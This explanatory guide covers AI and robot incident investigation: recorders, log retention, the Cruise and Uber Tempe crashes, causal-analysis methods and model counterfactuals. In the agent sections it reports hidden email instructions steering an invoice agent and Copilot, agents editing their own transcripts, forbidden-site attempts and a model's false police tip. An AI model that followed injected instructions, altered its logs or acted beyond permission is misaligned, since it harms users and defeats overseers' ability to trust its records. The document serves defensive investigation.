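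The clocks also have to agree. Suppose the robot's log shows it setting off at 12:03:10 and the operator's console shows her override at 12:03:12, so the robot seems to have moved on its own. If the console's clock is three seconds fast, she actually pressed the override at 12:03:09 by the robot's clock, one second before it moved. The company should synchronise its clocks routinely, and the technician should note any difference between them when copying the logs.

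The recorder rules now in force require much less than this table lists. US federal rules don't require carmakers to fit event data recorders, but they specify what any recorder fitted must store, including speed, throttle and braking for the five seconds before a crash. In December 2024, NHTSA lengthened this to 20 seconds and gave manufacturers until September 2027 to comply. A sudden change of speed or an airbag deployment triggers the recorder, and hitting a pedestrian may cause neither. The European Union has required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024.

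California requires autonomous cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a read-only form, and the data must be kept for three years. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping and applies in places including Europe and Japan, requires a log of each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators can use this log to tell whether the driver or the system was in control, but not why the car acted as it did.

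None of these rules requires object tracks or planned paths, and generally none of them applies to a pavement robot. The council would have to require the five kinds of data through the company's permit.

### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, has proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. He calls it an *ethical black box*, because he thinks it would be unethical not to have one. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes what the recorder should store for Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors. This includes compressed camera images and sound, commands to the motors, joint positions, the robot's speech, battery level, network status and location.

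The box should also record the high-level decisions of the robot's AI. For spoken commands, it would ideally keep both the sound and the text that the speech recogniser produced. An investigator could then tell whether the robot misheard an instruction or heard it correctly and did the wrong thing.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented accident. An elderly woman called Rose falls in her kitchen, and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The black box record of the previous 24 hours shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub linking the sensors in her flat, that its own cameras and other sensors were producing bad data, and that it never registered the fall. The robot had repeatedly asked aloud for help with the connection, but probably nobody in the flat understood the problem.

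Investigators learn the cause of the bad sensor data by interviewing the cleaner, who mentions that she wipes the whole robot with disinfectant every week, as the retirement complex requires. The recorder contains nothing that explains this, so with the recorder alone they might have blamed the manufacturer for poor sensors.

The researchers invented the accident, so the recorder naturally contains what the investigators need. A better trial would use investigators who don't know what happened. Winfield and colleagues planned three such mock accidents, involving an assisted-living robot, an educational or toy robot, and an autonomous vehicle. They would use real robots, and volunteers would play the victims, witnesses and investigators. The people staging each accident would know what happened, so they could identify what the recorder missed and what the investigators got wrong.

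The box has limited storage, so it overwrites old data, as aircraft recorders do after 17 to 25 hours. That is long enough for a plane crash because people notice it at once. If nobody had visited Rose for two days, a 24-hour recorder would have overwritten the data from her fall.

### What to keep for AI agents

Investigators need to know an AI agent's inputs, decisions and actions, as they would a robot's. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort this information into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. They also separate what belongs in an incident report from what the developer should share only when investigators ask, since much of the latter is private or commercially sensitive.

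| Information | Include in the report | Keep for investigators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts, such as tool results that reveal nothing about the user | Every input and output, including written reasoning, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation and access | The exact version, links to public documents, and non-sensitive settings | Training details, a log of changes between versions, and a secure way to run the same system again |
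| Tools | What each tool is, its version, and what it lets the agent do | What the agent did or tried to do with it, how it got access, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

Suppose an agent that handles a company's invoices pays a forged one, and its final message is "Invoice paid". An investigator would need other records to learn what went wrong. The activity log shows the email that contained the invoice, including an instruction in white text to skip the usual checks. Logs should also cover the *scaffolding*, the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools. Here they show that a filter for malicious text let the email through. The change log shows that an engineer had loosened the filter a week earlier, and the payment tool's records show that the agent had permission to pay up to $50,000 without approval.

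Ezell and colleagues use a case from 2025 to show how little evidence outsiders usually get. Researchers found that a malicious email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices described what could happen but omitted the logs and the design of Copilot's defences. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as an attack or had recognised them and complied anyway.

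Three US agencies, CISA, NIST and the NSA, issued joint guidance on 16 October 2026 under the title *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

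The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the practice for preserving and checking evidence. Developers should keep the model, its intermediate versions from training, the environment in which the agent ran, and the network logs, to the extent an investigation needs them. They should also keep records of actions that the safeguards rejected. A blocked attempt to open a forbidden website leaves no trace outside the company, but it is a near miss, and fifty such attempts may reveal what the agent was trying to do. People should verify the key facts, and AI models from a different family should cross-check them. METR's investigators at OpenAI did not have this cross-check.

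The guidance recommends single-use computers for agents where possible. This limits the damage an agent can do, but it also destroys evidence unless someone copies each computer before the system deletes it. The guidance also defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and it counts instructions that an attacker hides in an email as instructions. The forged invoice would therefore fall outside the definition. But the company could not know that without reading the email, so it has to keep the same records for both kinds of event.

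The advice will probably change soon. NIST plans to update its general guidance on incident response for AI and may do the same for its guidance on managing logs, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Cruise had the evidence by morning

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and then dragged her. The crash shows that a company can record nearly everything and still leave its regulators badly informed. Fortune (2024) reports that the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and started to pull over.

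The engineering firm Exponent, which analysed the crash for Cruise, found that a side camera had shown the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. To establish this, Exponent needed both the video, which showed that she was in view, and the object tracks, which showed that the software had lost her.

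Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what staff had told the authorities. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, reconstructs the night of the crash from time-stamped messages. Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. It gave a copy to the police, who in exchange let Cruise take the car instead of impounding it, which left the most important piece of evidence with the company that had the most to lose from it.

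A 45-second video from nine cameras showed the dragging and was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system alerted staff only when all the car's data had finished uploading, at 6:28. A contractor had photographed a trail of blood on the road, and those pictures were in a company database by 2:23. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 onwards, but it kept no record of who looked at which picture. At 3:45, an engineer worked out from other data that the car had probably moved with the woman underneath, and posted this in a chat channel with 77 people.

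Before meeting Cruise that morning, NHTSA had asked in writing how the car moved after the impact and whether it could tell that someone was trapped. Notes from Cruise's preparation describe the dragging as the "biggest issue candidly", but nobody from Cruise mentioned it at the meeting. The staff planned to play the full video and wait for questions, but the engineer was playing it from home, and the picture kept freezing or going blank. Cruise sent NHTSA the file within hours, but its communications staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman.

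California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it a video that left out the dragging. Cruise's employees said they had played the full video. Quinn Emanuel concluded that they had played it or tried to, but a forensic examination could not determine which video the department saw. An evidence register should therefore also cover what the company shows or sends to others. If Cruise had emailed the file with its hash before the meeting, there would have been a record of which video the department received.

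Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. It had not interviewed the regulators. The firm did not learn until after Cruise had laid off much of its staff in December that two remote operators had reportedly noticed the impact or the movement that followed. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. Smith (2024), a law professor, adds that General Motors was also a client of the firm, and that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

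The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. By January the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating, Smart Cities Dive reported. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the utilities commission $112,500, on top of its $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA. That November it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

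That admission is hard to reconcile with what the law firm had found about intent ten months earlier. The firm's timeline still deserves trust because it relies on messages sent at the time, but its judgement of what its client's employees intended relies much more on what they said afterwards.

### Logs that the system cannot change

Investigators of the Cruise crash could assume that the car had not edited its own log, but investigators of AI agents cannot safely assume this, because an agent may be able to write to the computer that stores its records. In the break-in at Hugging Face, agents had made small changes to parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined at OpenAI. Developers should send each log entry, as the action happens, to a separate computer that the agent cannot access.

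Hashes can reveal later changes to a log, even by an employee. The logging program calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash, so altering entry 500 changes its hash and every hash after it. A person who controls the logging computer could recalculate all of those hashes, so the company should send the latest hash to an outsider, such as the council, every day. The outsider can't read the log's contents from the hash but can use it to prove that somebody changed them.

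A gap in a log can be as misleading as a false entry. If a robot writes an entry only when it sends a command, an hour without entries could mean that it stood still or that the recorder failed. Designers can avoid this ambiguity by having the recorder write a short entry every second, even when nothing happens.

Investigators can best check an agent's log against a record that somebody else made. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive whose company sells security services recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and comparing it with the logs of the systems it acted on. The advice is sound despite his commercial interest. If the invoice agent's log lists 40 payments and the bank's lists 41, the investigator can look for the payment that doesn't match. Even if nobody has altered the transcript, the agent's written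 reasoning may not be the real cause of what it did.

### Privacy, storage costs and trade secrets

A delivery robot films everyone it passes, including children and people entering a clinic. Keeping every image for years would be intrusive even if no investigator ever looked at them, and the images could be stolen. An AI agent's log can be even more sensitive, because people give agents their bank details, medical questions and passwords.

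Storage costs also give companies a reason to keep less data, though usually a weaker one than they claim. Suppose forty robots each record 3.6 gigabytes of compressed video an hour for twelve hours a day. Together they produce about 1.7 terabytes a day. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing a year's worth would cost about $12,600 a month. If the company keeps the video for only a week, but keeps the tracks, paths, commands and messages for a year, and these take up 2% as much space as the video, the bill drops to about $500 a month. Deleting the older video also removes most of the pictures of passers-by.

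If the retention period is short, logs may be deleted before anyone notices the event. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an Anthropic model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July and that the company detected it in late September. The TechRadar article puts the delay at 72 days. If the only copy of the log had been deleted after 30 days, it would have been gone six weeks before anyone looked for it.

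When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies similarly set a default period and extend it when something goes wrong, with a longer default for agents that handle money or have access to people's accounts. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer stores nothing, and the paper suggests restricting who qualifies for these. Such customers could keep their own logs, but somebody has to agree to that before the first incident.

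An automatic rule could save the robots' video from around every override, sudden stop and complaint. Each clip should continue for several minutes after the event, because in the Cruise crash the car dragged the woman after the first impact. Access should require two people, and the system should record what each of them opens, which Cruise's database could not do.

Trade secrets are easier to protect than privacy, because investigators can often examine a model without taking a copy away. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work at the developer's premises or through a restricted connection, with technical help from the developer's staff. The developer has to keep the model in a runnable form. OpenAI's decision to encrypt the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack protected it from theft but prevented investigators from testing it.

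## Establishing the chain of causes

Once the evidence is safe, investigators have to work out which events led to the harm. This is hardest when several people and pieces of software could each have prevented it, as in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A test car from Uber's self-driving division was driving itself along a lit avenue when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. An Uber employee, called the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software went wrong.

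### The last six seconds

Investigators put events in order before they try to explain them. The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which combines the car's records with video of the operator. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
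| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 44 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | Lidar detects her, and the label changes to "other", an unknown object that the software assumes is standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | The label changes back to "vehicle", again standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | The software predicts that this "vehicle" will drive along the next lane |
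| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | The label switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 | The label changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | 44 | The label is "other" again, now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | The label is "bicycle", fully in the car's path, and the software recognises an emergency but holds back from braking |
| 1 | 43 | The operator looks up |
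| 0.2 | 41 | The software sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

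Uber had deliberately programmed the pause that began 1.2 seconds before impact. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Without this delay, false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether.

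The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

The operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no interaction.

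### Testing each factor

To apply the counterfactual test, investigators ask whether the outcome would still have happened had one factor been different. They can sometimes rerun an AI model with one thing changed, but they can't rerun the Tempe crash, so they have to rely on physics, simulations and judgement. The strength of the answer varies a lot from one factor to the next.

The operator's attention passes the test most clearly. The NTSB allowed for the fact that drivers in a bend do not usually look beyond the travel lanes, and the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. Even that is cautious. Police tests showed that the car could slow at 0.92 g, and the distance a car needs to stop is

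d = v² / 2a

At 44 mph, the braking distance is about 70 feet, which the car covered in 1.1 seconds. If the operator had already been braking fully that long before impact, the car would have stopped just short of the woman.

Volvo's braking probably passes too. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, and in 17 of them the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. But Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system was also designed to handle pedestrians only when the car was travelling at up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

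Uber simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of its software. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. By then, engineers had changed several things, including how the software kept the history of moving objects and whether it allowed for people crossing mid-block. The simulation therefore shows that better software would have saved her, but it doesn't show which change would have done so.

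The effect of the missing second operator is harder to judge, because no simulation can show how the operator would have behaved with a colleague in the car. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. The person with the laptop might also have missed Herzberg, but few people would stream a television show at work beside a colleague.

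### Too many causes, and causes that hide

Many factors pass the counterfactual test, including useless ones. The car spent 7.5 minutes of its trip stopped in traffic, and if one red light had lasted ten seconds longer, Herzberg would have crossed the road before the car arrived. But a longer red light is as likely to cause the next crash as to prevent it, so nobody can learn anything from it. Investigators therefore also ask whether a factor made this kind of accident more likely in general. The lack of working emergency brakes did, because such brakes would help on any night.

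The opposite problem is that a real cause can fail the test because another cause would have produced the same result. Uber's rules for emergency braking are an example. The software had to wait one second, could not brake hard just to soften an impact, and could increase its braking only slowly. It also could not brake harder than 0.71 g, which was less than the car could manage. The table gives a rough calculation, based on the recorded speeds, of what would have happened if Uber had removed some of these restrictions. The calculation ignores delays in the brakes themselves.

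| Restriction removed | Approximate speed at impact |
| --- | --- |
| The one-second wait only | Just under 39 mph |
| The rule against braking to soften an impact only | 39 mph |
| Both of these | 30 to 35 mph |
| Both, with braking allowed to build up four times as fast | 22 mph |
| All of them, with full braking at once | The car stops about 5 feet short |

If only the wait had been removed, the software would have determined a second earlier that it couldn't avoid the crash, but it still would not have braked hard. Removing only the rule against braking hard to soften an impact would have left it just 0.2 seconds to brake. An investigator who tested the two separately would conclude that neither was a cause, although together they took away most of the car's last chance to slow down. Testing factors in combination avoids this error when two of them prevent the same safety response.

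An action can also pass the counterfactual test without deserving criticism. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019) recounts that Uber moved its planned testing to Arizona after California revoked its cars' registrations in a dispute over permits. Had California been more lenient, the car in the Tempe collision might never have been there, but it would be absurd to recommend leniency for that reason.

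### Four ways to arrange the causes

Investigators still have to work out how the factors that pass the test are connected. They have several methods for this, and each draws attention to a different aspect of this crash.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University in Germany, developed *why-because analysis* in the 1990s, using the philosopher David Lewis's account of causation. The analyst writes the accident at the top of a page, puts its immediate causes underneath, and repeats the process for each cause. Every link has to pass the counterfactual test, which means that the effect would not have happened without the cause. The analyst then checks whether the causes under each event would together have been enough to produce it, because if they would not, at least one cause is missing.

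The second check is the useful one in the Tempe case. If the analyst writes "the software recognised the danger too late" and gives "the pedestrian's label kept changing" as the only cause, the explanation is incomplete, because software that kept a record of her path could have predicted where she was going under any label. The analyst has to add "the software discarded her path when the label changed", which is the fault an engineer can repair. The method works less well for causes that aren't definite events. For example, it is hard to say exactly what would have been different if Uber had had a better safety culture.

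James Reason, a British psychologist, described accidents as the failure of several layers of defence, usually pictured as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes happen to line up. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026) applies a version of the model to the Tempe collision and explains Reason's distinction between active and latent failures by who commits them and how long they take to have an effect. An active failure, such as looking at a phone, does harm almost at once. A latent failure is usually a decision by designers or managers that does no harm until something else goes wrong.

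| Layer of defence | The hole in it | Kind of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting where people will walk | The software discarded Herzberg's path with each new label | Latent |
| Uber's emergency braking | It waited a second, then did not brake hard | Latent |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Uber had switched it off | Latent |
| The operator | She was looking at her phone | Active |
| A second operator | Uber had removed the role about five months earlier | Latent |
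| Checks by supervisors | The cars filmed their operators, but supervisors rarely watched | Latent |

Five of the six gaps in the safeguards existed before the car left the garage. The Swiss cheese model is misleading in one respect, because it suggests that these gaps lined up by chance. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automation less carefully the more reliable it is, a tendency called *automation complacency*. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and its good record probably contributed to her inattention. Uber's braking rules, however, relied on her staying attentive.

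*AcciMap*, which the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997, spreads the causes over levels from equipment to government and joins them with arrows. Stanton's version for Tempe has eight levels:

- international influences, such as the absence of a standard for testing automated cars
- national committees, with a similar gap in technical standards
- federal and state government, including the Arizona governor's encouragement of testing
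- regulators, including California's dispute with Uber
- company management and local government, including the race to release the first driverless car
- technical and operational management, including the eight-hour shifts with one operator
- the drive itself, including the phone and the late swerve
- equipment and surroundings, including a brick path on the central reservation that led people to a place with no crosswalk

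The journal version, *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, counts 19 people or organisations and 39 decisions, actions and events. Of the methods described here, only AcciMap and CAST, described next, cover every level from equipment to government. But an arrow on an AcciMap may mean only that one thing influenced another. An international standard might have made Uber keep two operators, or Uber might have ignored it, and the diagram would look the same in both cases.

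CAST, the investigator's counterpart to STPA, works through the same kind of control structure. Analysts take five steps:

1. Gather the facts and name the hazard. Here it is a test car that does not keep clear of a person in the road.
2. Draw the control structure. Arizona's transport department oversees Uber, Uber's managers oversee supervisors, the supervisors oversee the operator, and the operator and the software both control the car.
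3. Take each controller in turn and ask what it did, what it should have done, and why its action made sense given what it knew.
4. Look for weaknesses that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or changes that nobody reviewed.
5. Recommend changes to the structure.

In the third and fourth steps, the software and the operator each relied on the other in the same second. The software paused so that the operator could take over, but it did not tell her that it was pausing and had no information about whether she was watching the road. She had seen it drive well for months and could easily have believed that it would brake for a person. Better attention from the operator would have saved Herzberg. An alarm one or two seconds earlier might also have saved her, and is much easier to guarantee than an operator's attention.

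CAST takes longer than the other methods. Stanton's panel of three experts rated it high for complexity and time required, and AcciMap low for both. In a small investigation, investigators can reasonably draw the layers or an AcciMap in an afternoon, then use why-because analysis on the few links that matter most.

### From Uber's decisions to the impact

All four methods are compatible with one short chain of causes. Uber's managers wanted more test cars on the road, so they put one operator in each car instead of two. Supervisors seldom watched the recordings, so nobody stopped this operator from watching her phone. Engineers had switched off the Volvo's automatic braking and relied on her to respond in emergencies, so the software took no action when it detected the danger. By the time she looked up, the car was about one second from Herzberg.

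Some of these links are better supported than others. Uber told investigators that having one operator per car let it run more cars, and the braking rules are documented. The link between Uber's supervision and the operator's phone use is the weakest, because nobody can be sure that more checks would have changed what the operator did. There is some evidence for it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Those checks were infrequent and usually followed a report, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash.

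### Who comes first in the probable cause

The NTSB's formal statement of probable cause was that the operator failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It named three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department, as contributing factors.

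The rest of the report puts less emphasis on the operator. Of its 19 findings, two are about her conduct and eleven are about Uber. None of its six recommendations concerns her. Two are for NHTSA, two for Arizona, one for an association of state vehicle authorities and one for Uber. According to the report's summary, the investigation focused on Uber's safety culture and on the need for rules about testing.

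The same facts would support another statement: "The probable cause was Uber's decision to test unfinished software on public roads with one unsupervised operator as the last defence. Contributing to the crash was the operator's use of her phone." The chain of causes is the same, but a reader who sees only the first sentence would now blame the company. The counterfactual test can't be used to choose between the two versions, because both factors pass it.

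The board had good reasons for its order. The evidence about the operator is the strongest in the report. She knew that Uber prohibited phones and put hers in place before the car left the garage, which looks more like a deliberate choice than attention that slowly faded. But the NTSB also calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and says that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. If that is right, Uber gave her a task that people predictably do badly and then rarely checked how she was doing it. An investigator who wants to prevent the next crash should probably put Uber first, since Uber could change the arrangement for every car, while one who wants to name the last clear chance to avoid this crash would put the operator first.

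The courts also dealt only with the operator, although the board's statement is not a legal verdict. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The phrase "human error" can shift attention in the same way. In Senate testimony about the Tempe investigation, the NTSB said that most of the 36,560 road deaths in 2018 could be directly linked to human error, and that automation could reduce them. In Tempe, the human error was a failure to supervise automation. Because the phrase covers both drunk driving and lapses in a tedious monitoring job, it does not help anyone decide what to change.

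A commissioner can reduce the effect of wording by asking for the causes as a diagram or a numbered list of equally important causes, with the evidence for each. If the law requires a single probable cause, the statement of that cause should at least include the decision that made the last person's mistake so dangerous.

### Do different analysts find the same causes?

If two competent analysts apply the same method to the same evidence and find different causes, their findings reflect the analysts more than the accident. Few researchers have tested how often analysts using the same method agree. Stanton and colleagues compared eight methods and found "scant, if any" information on reliability for most of them. Their panel rated the evidence of reliability high for fault trees, an older method that breaks a failure into combinations of smaller ones, and medium for AcciMap. It gave CAST no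 rating. Stanton and colleagues worry that different people will produce different AcciMaps because the method has no standard list of causes to choose from.

Most of the experiments concern a checklist version of Reason's model, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Its creators, Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell, reported in 2001 that analysts who used it to classify the causes of commercial aviation accidents agreed well, scoring about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance. In 2010 Nikki Olsen and Steven Shorrock tested an Australian military version with air traffic controllers. They compared each controller's answers with those of other controllers, those of the original analysts, and the same controller's answers months later. Agreement was low in all three comparisons, even for the broad categories, and they concluded that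 the system was unreliable for the controllers' unit.

The two results are compatible. Wiegmann and Shappell's analysts sorted causes that official investigators had already identified, which is easier than deciding what the causes were. Their result is therefore weak evidence that two teams starting from raw logs would agree.

The published analyses of Tempe illustrate a related problem, which Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel named "what you look for is what you find" in a 2009 study of investigation manuals. Appicharla added a search for biases to Reason's model and found latent causes that were biases. Stanton used a method with eight levels and found causes on all eight. The NTSB compared Uber with a standard four-part scheme for safety management and found deficiencies in all four parts. All of these findings may be right, but none of the methods could easily have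 produced a different kind of answer.

A method of analysis also cannot correct wrong facts. Stanton's AcciMap appeared in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB's final report, and relied on early accounts. Stanton suggested that Herzberg may have missed the signs against crossing because the road had no lighting, but NTSB investigators visited at night and found that the streetlights lit her path well enough for a driver to see her. Stanton also wrote that Uber had disabled the Volvo's braking to avoid a jerky ride, while Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the braking system was incompatible with Uber's own system. The first explanation would lead an engineer to retune the brakes, and the second to change the radar frequency, as Uber did. Each box on a diagram should cite its evidence so that readers can correct it when better evidence appears.

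Investigators can check agreement in their own case with little extra work. Two people separately draw the causes from the same file, compare the results before discussing them, and report where they still differ. They should compare the links as well as the factors, because two analysts could both list the phone and the missing second operator yet disagree about whether one led to the other.

### Hindsight bias

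People who know an outcome tend to think it was easy to foresee. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people read the same account of an 1814 war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each outcome had been. Those who had not been told the result gave a British victory about a one in three chance, while those who had been told that Britain won put it above one half. A related error is *outcome bias*, judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by how good it was at the time.

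Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the events in Tempe were "predictable except for the exact time and place". But some of the records available in February 2018 would have reassured a manager who looked at them. From September 2016 until the crash, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The operator had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

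To guard against hindsight, investigators reconstruct what each person knew at the time of the decision, using only documents from before the accident. They can also look at what others in the same position did. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as Cruise, used two safety drivers. Uber's training covered pedestrians who cross mid-block, and its operators routinely encountered them, so its engineers could have known that the software would too. Uber was also already catching operators with phones. It is therefore fair to criticize Uber for the single operator and the missing pedestrian predictions, even without any knowledge of the crash. It is much less fair to expect anyone to have foreseen the exact sequence of changing labels.

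Another safeguard is to describe the decision to engineers who have not heard about the accident and ask them what could go wrong. If none of them mentions the hazard, the investigator should hesitate to call it obvious. Such engineers would be hard to find for a crash as famous as the one in Tempe.

Worry about hindsight can also go too far. Appicharla argues that Leveson, who developed CAST, puts too much emphasis on it. CAST analysts try to explain why each action seemed sensible at the time, and a sympathetic enough analyst can make almost any action seem sensible. Investigators must still be able to conclude that a company had the information and did not use it.

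### Where to stop, and the single root cause

Every cause has its own causes, so an investigation has no natural end. Rasmussen observed that analysts stop when they run out of information, reach an explanation that feels familiar, or find something they know how to fix. An engineer may therefore stop at the software, while a lawyer investigating the same accident may stop at the operator.

The same objection applies to where the board stopped in Tempe. Its probable cause statement includes Arizona's oversight but not NHTSA's, although the board found NHTSA's process for assessing developers' safety reports inadequate and addressed two recommendations to the agency. Stanton extends the chain to missing international standards and competition between companies. Neither boundary is wrong, but readers need to know why the investigators chose it. Investigators can set a rule beforehand, such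 as following each branch until the evidence runs out or until they reach a body that could have acted differently. They can then record which condition ended each branch.

The search for one "root cause" makes an arbitrary choice look like a discovery. A popular technique is to ask "why?" five times, but the result depends on the first answer. If the car hit Herzberg because the operator didn't brake, the next answers are that she was watching her phone, that nobody was checking, and that Uber had no safety department to insist on it. If the car hit her because the software didn't brake, the next answers are the one-second wait, the fear of false alarms and the unfinished state of the software. Both lines of questioning are sound, though one leads to Uber's safety management and the other to its software development.

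People who defend the idea of a root cause reasonably point out that managers can't act on 39 boxes at once. Investigators can help managers without pretending that there was only one cause, by marking which links passed the counterfactual test, how strong the evidence is for each, and which factors would also make other accidents more likely. In Tempe, the Volvo's disabled brakes would rank high on all three counts, and the missing international standard would rank low on the first two.

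## Finding causes inside a learned model

In Tempe, engineers could find and rewrite the lines of code that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. A learned component has no such lines, because training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough, and no single weight means "this is a pedestrian". Investigators can have every weight and still not know why the component acted as it did.

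Investigators make more progress by splitting "why" into separate questions. Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard in the middle of a roundabout and the car behind hits it.

- What *triggered* the braking? Perhaps it was a red truck ahead.
- What *disposition*, or general tendency, did the braking show? The car may take any large red object for a red traffic light, or only this truck at this angle.
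- What in training produced the disposition? There may have been few red trucks in the training pictures.

People easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to all of them. A company that finds out about the truck and adds pictures of it to the training data still doesn't know whether the car will brake for a red awning.

### Replaying a crash with one thing changed

The red truck comes from a simulated accident that *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) examines. A learned component in the car uses the camera image to estimate the probability that the car should brake, and ordinary code then compares the estimate with a threshold of 0.1. The estimate is normally close to zero when no red light is in view, but the truck raised it to about 0.2, so the car made an emergency stop.

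The method automates the counterfactual test. Software replays the crash in a simulator and, without changing the car's driving program, searches for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the crash. Removing the truck was enough, so the truck was the trigger. The software then compares the messages that parts of the driving program sent one another in the replays with and without the truck, to see which part deviated first. Finally, it puts the truck back and varies that part's settings. The car must still drive as it originally did until just before the crash, which rules out trivial solutions such as leaving it parked. Raising the braking threshold got the car through the roundabout, but raising its top speed did not.

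Feng and colleagues tried this on 144 simulated accidents of twelve types. They found a trigger for every type and a responsible setting for ten. In the other two, the program lacked a feature it needed, such as a way to avoid vehicles coming from the side.

Changing the threshold setting, though, does not stop the learned component from mistaking a truck for a red light. In another accident, the same driving program braked for the wrong traffic light, and the search had to raise the threshold to 0.9 to prevent it. A car with that setting would ignore a real red light that the component rated at 0.8. Feng and colleagues say that their tool can help to tune such settings but does not fix them. If a single learned network handles everything from camera to steering, the tool can find only the trigger.

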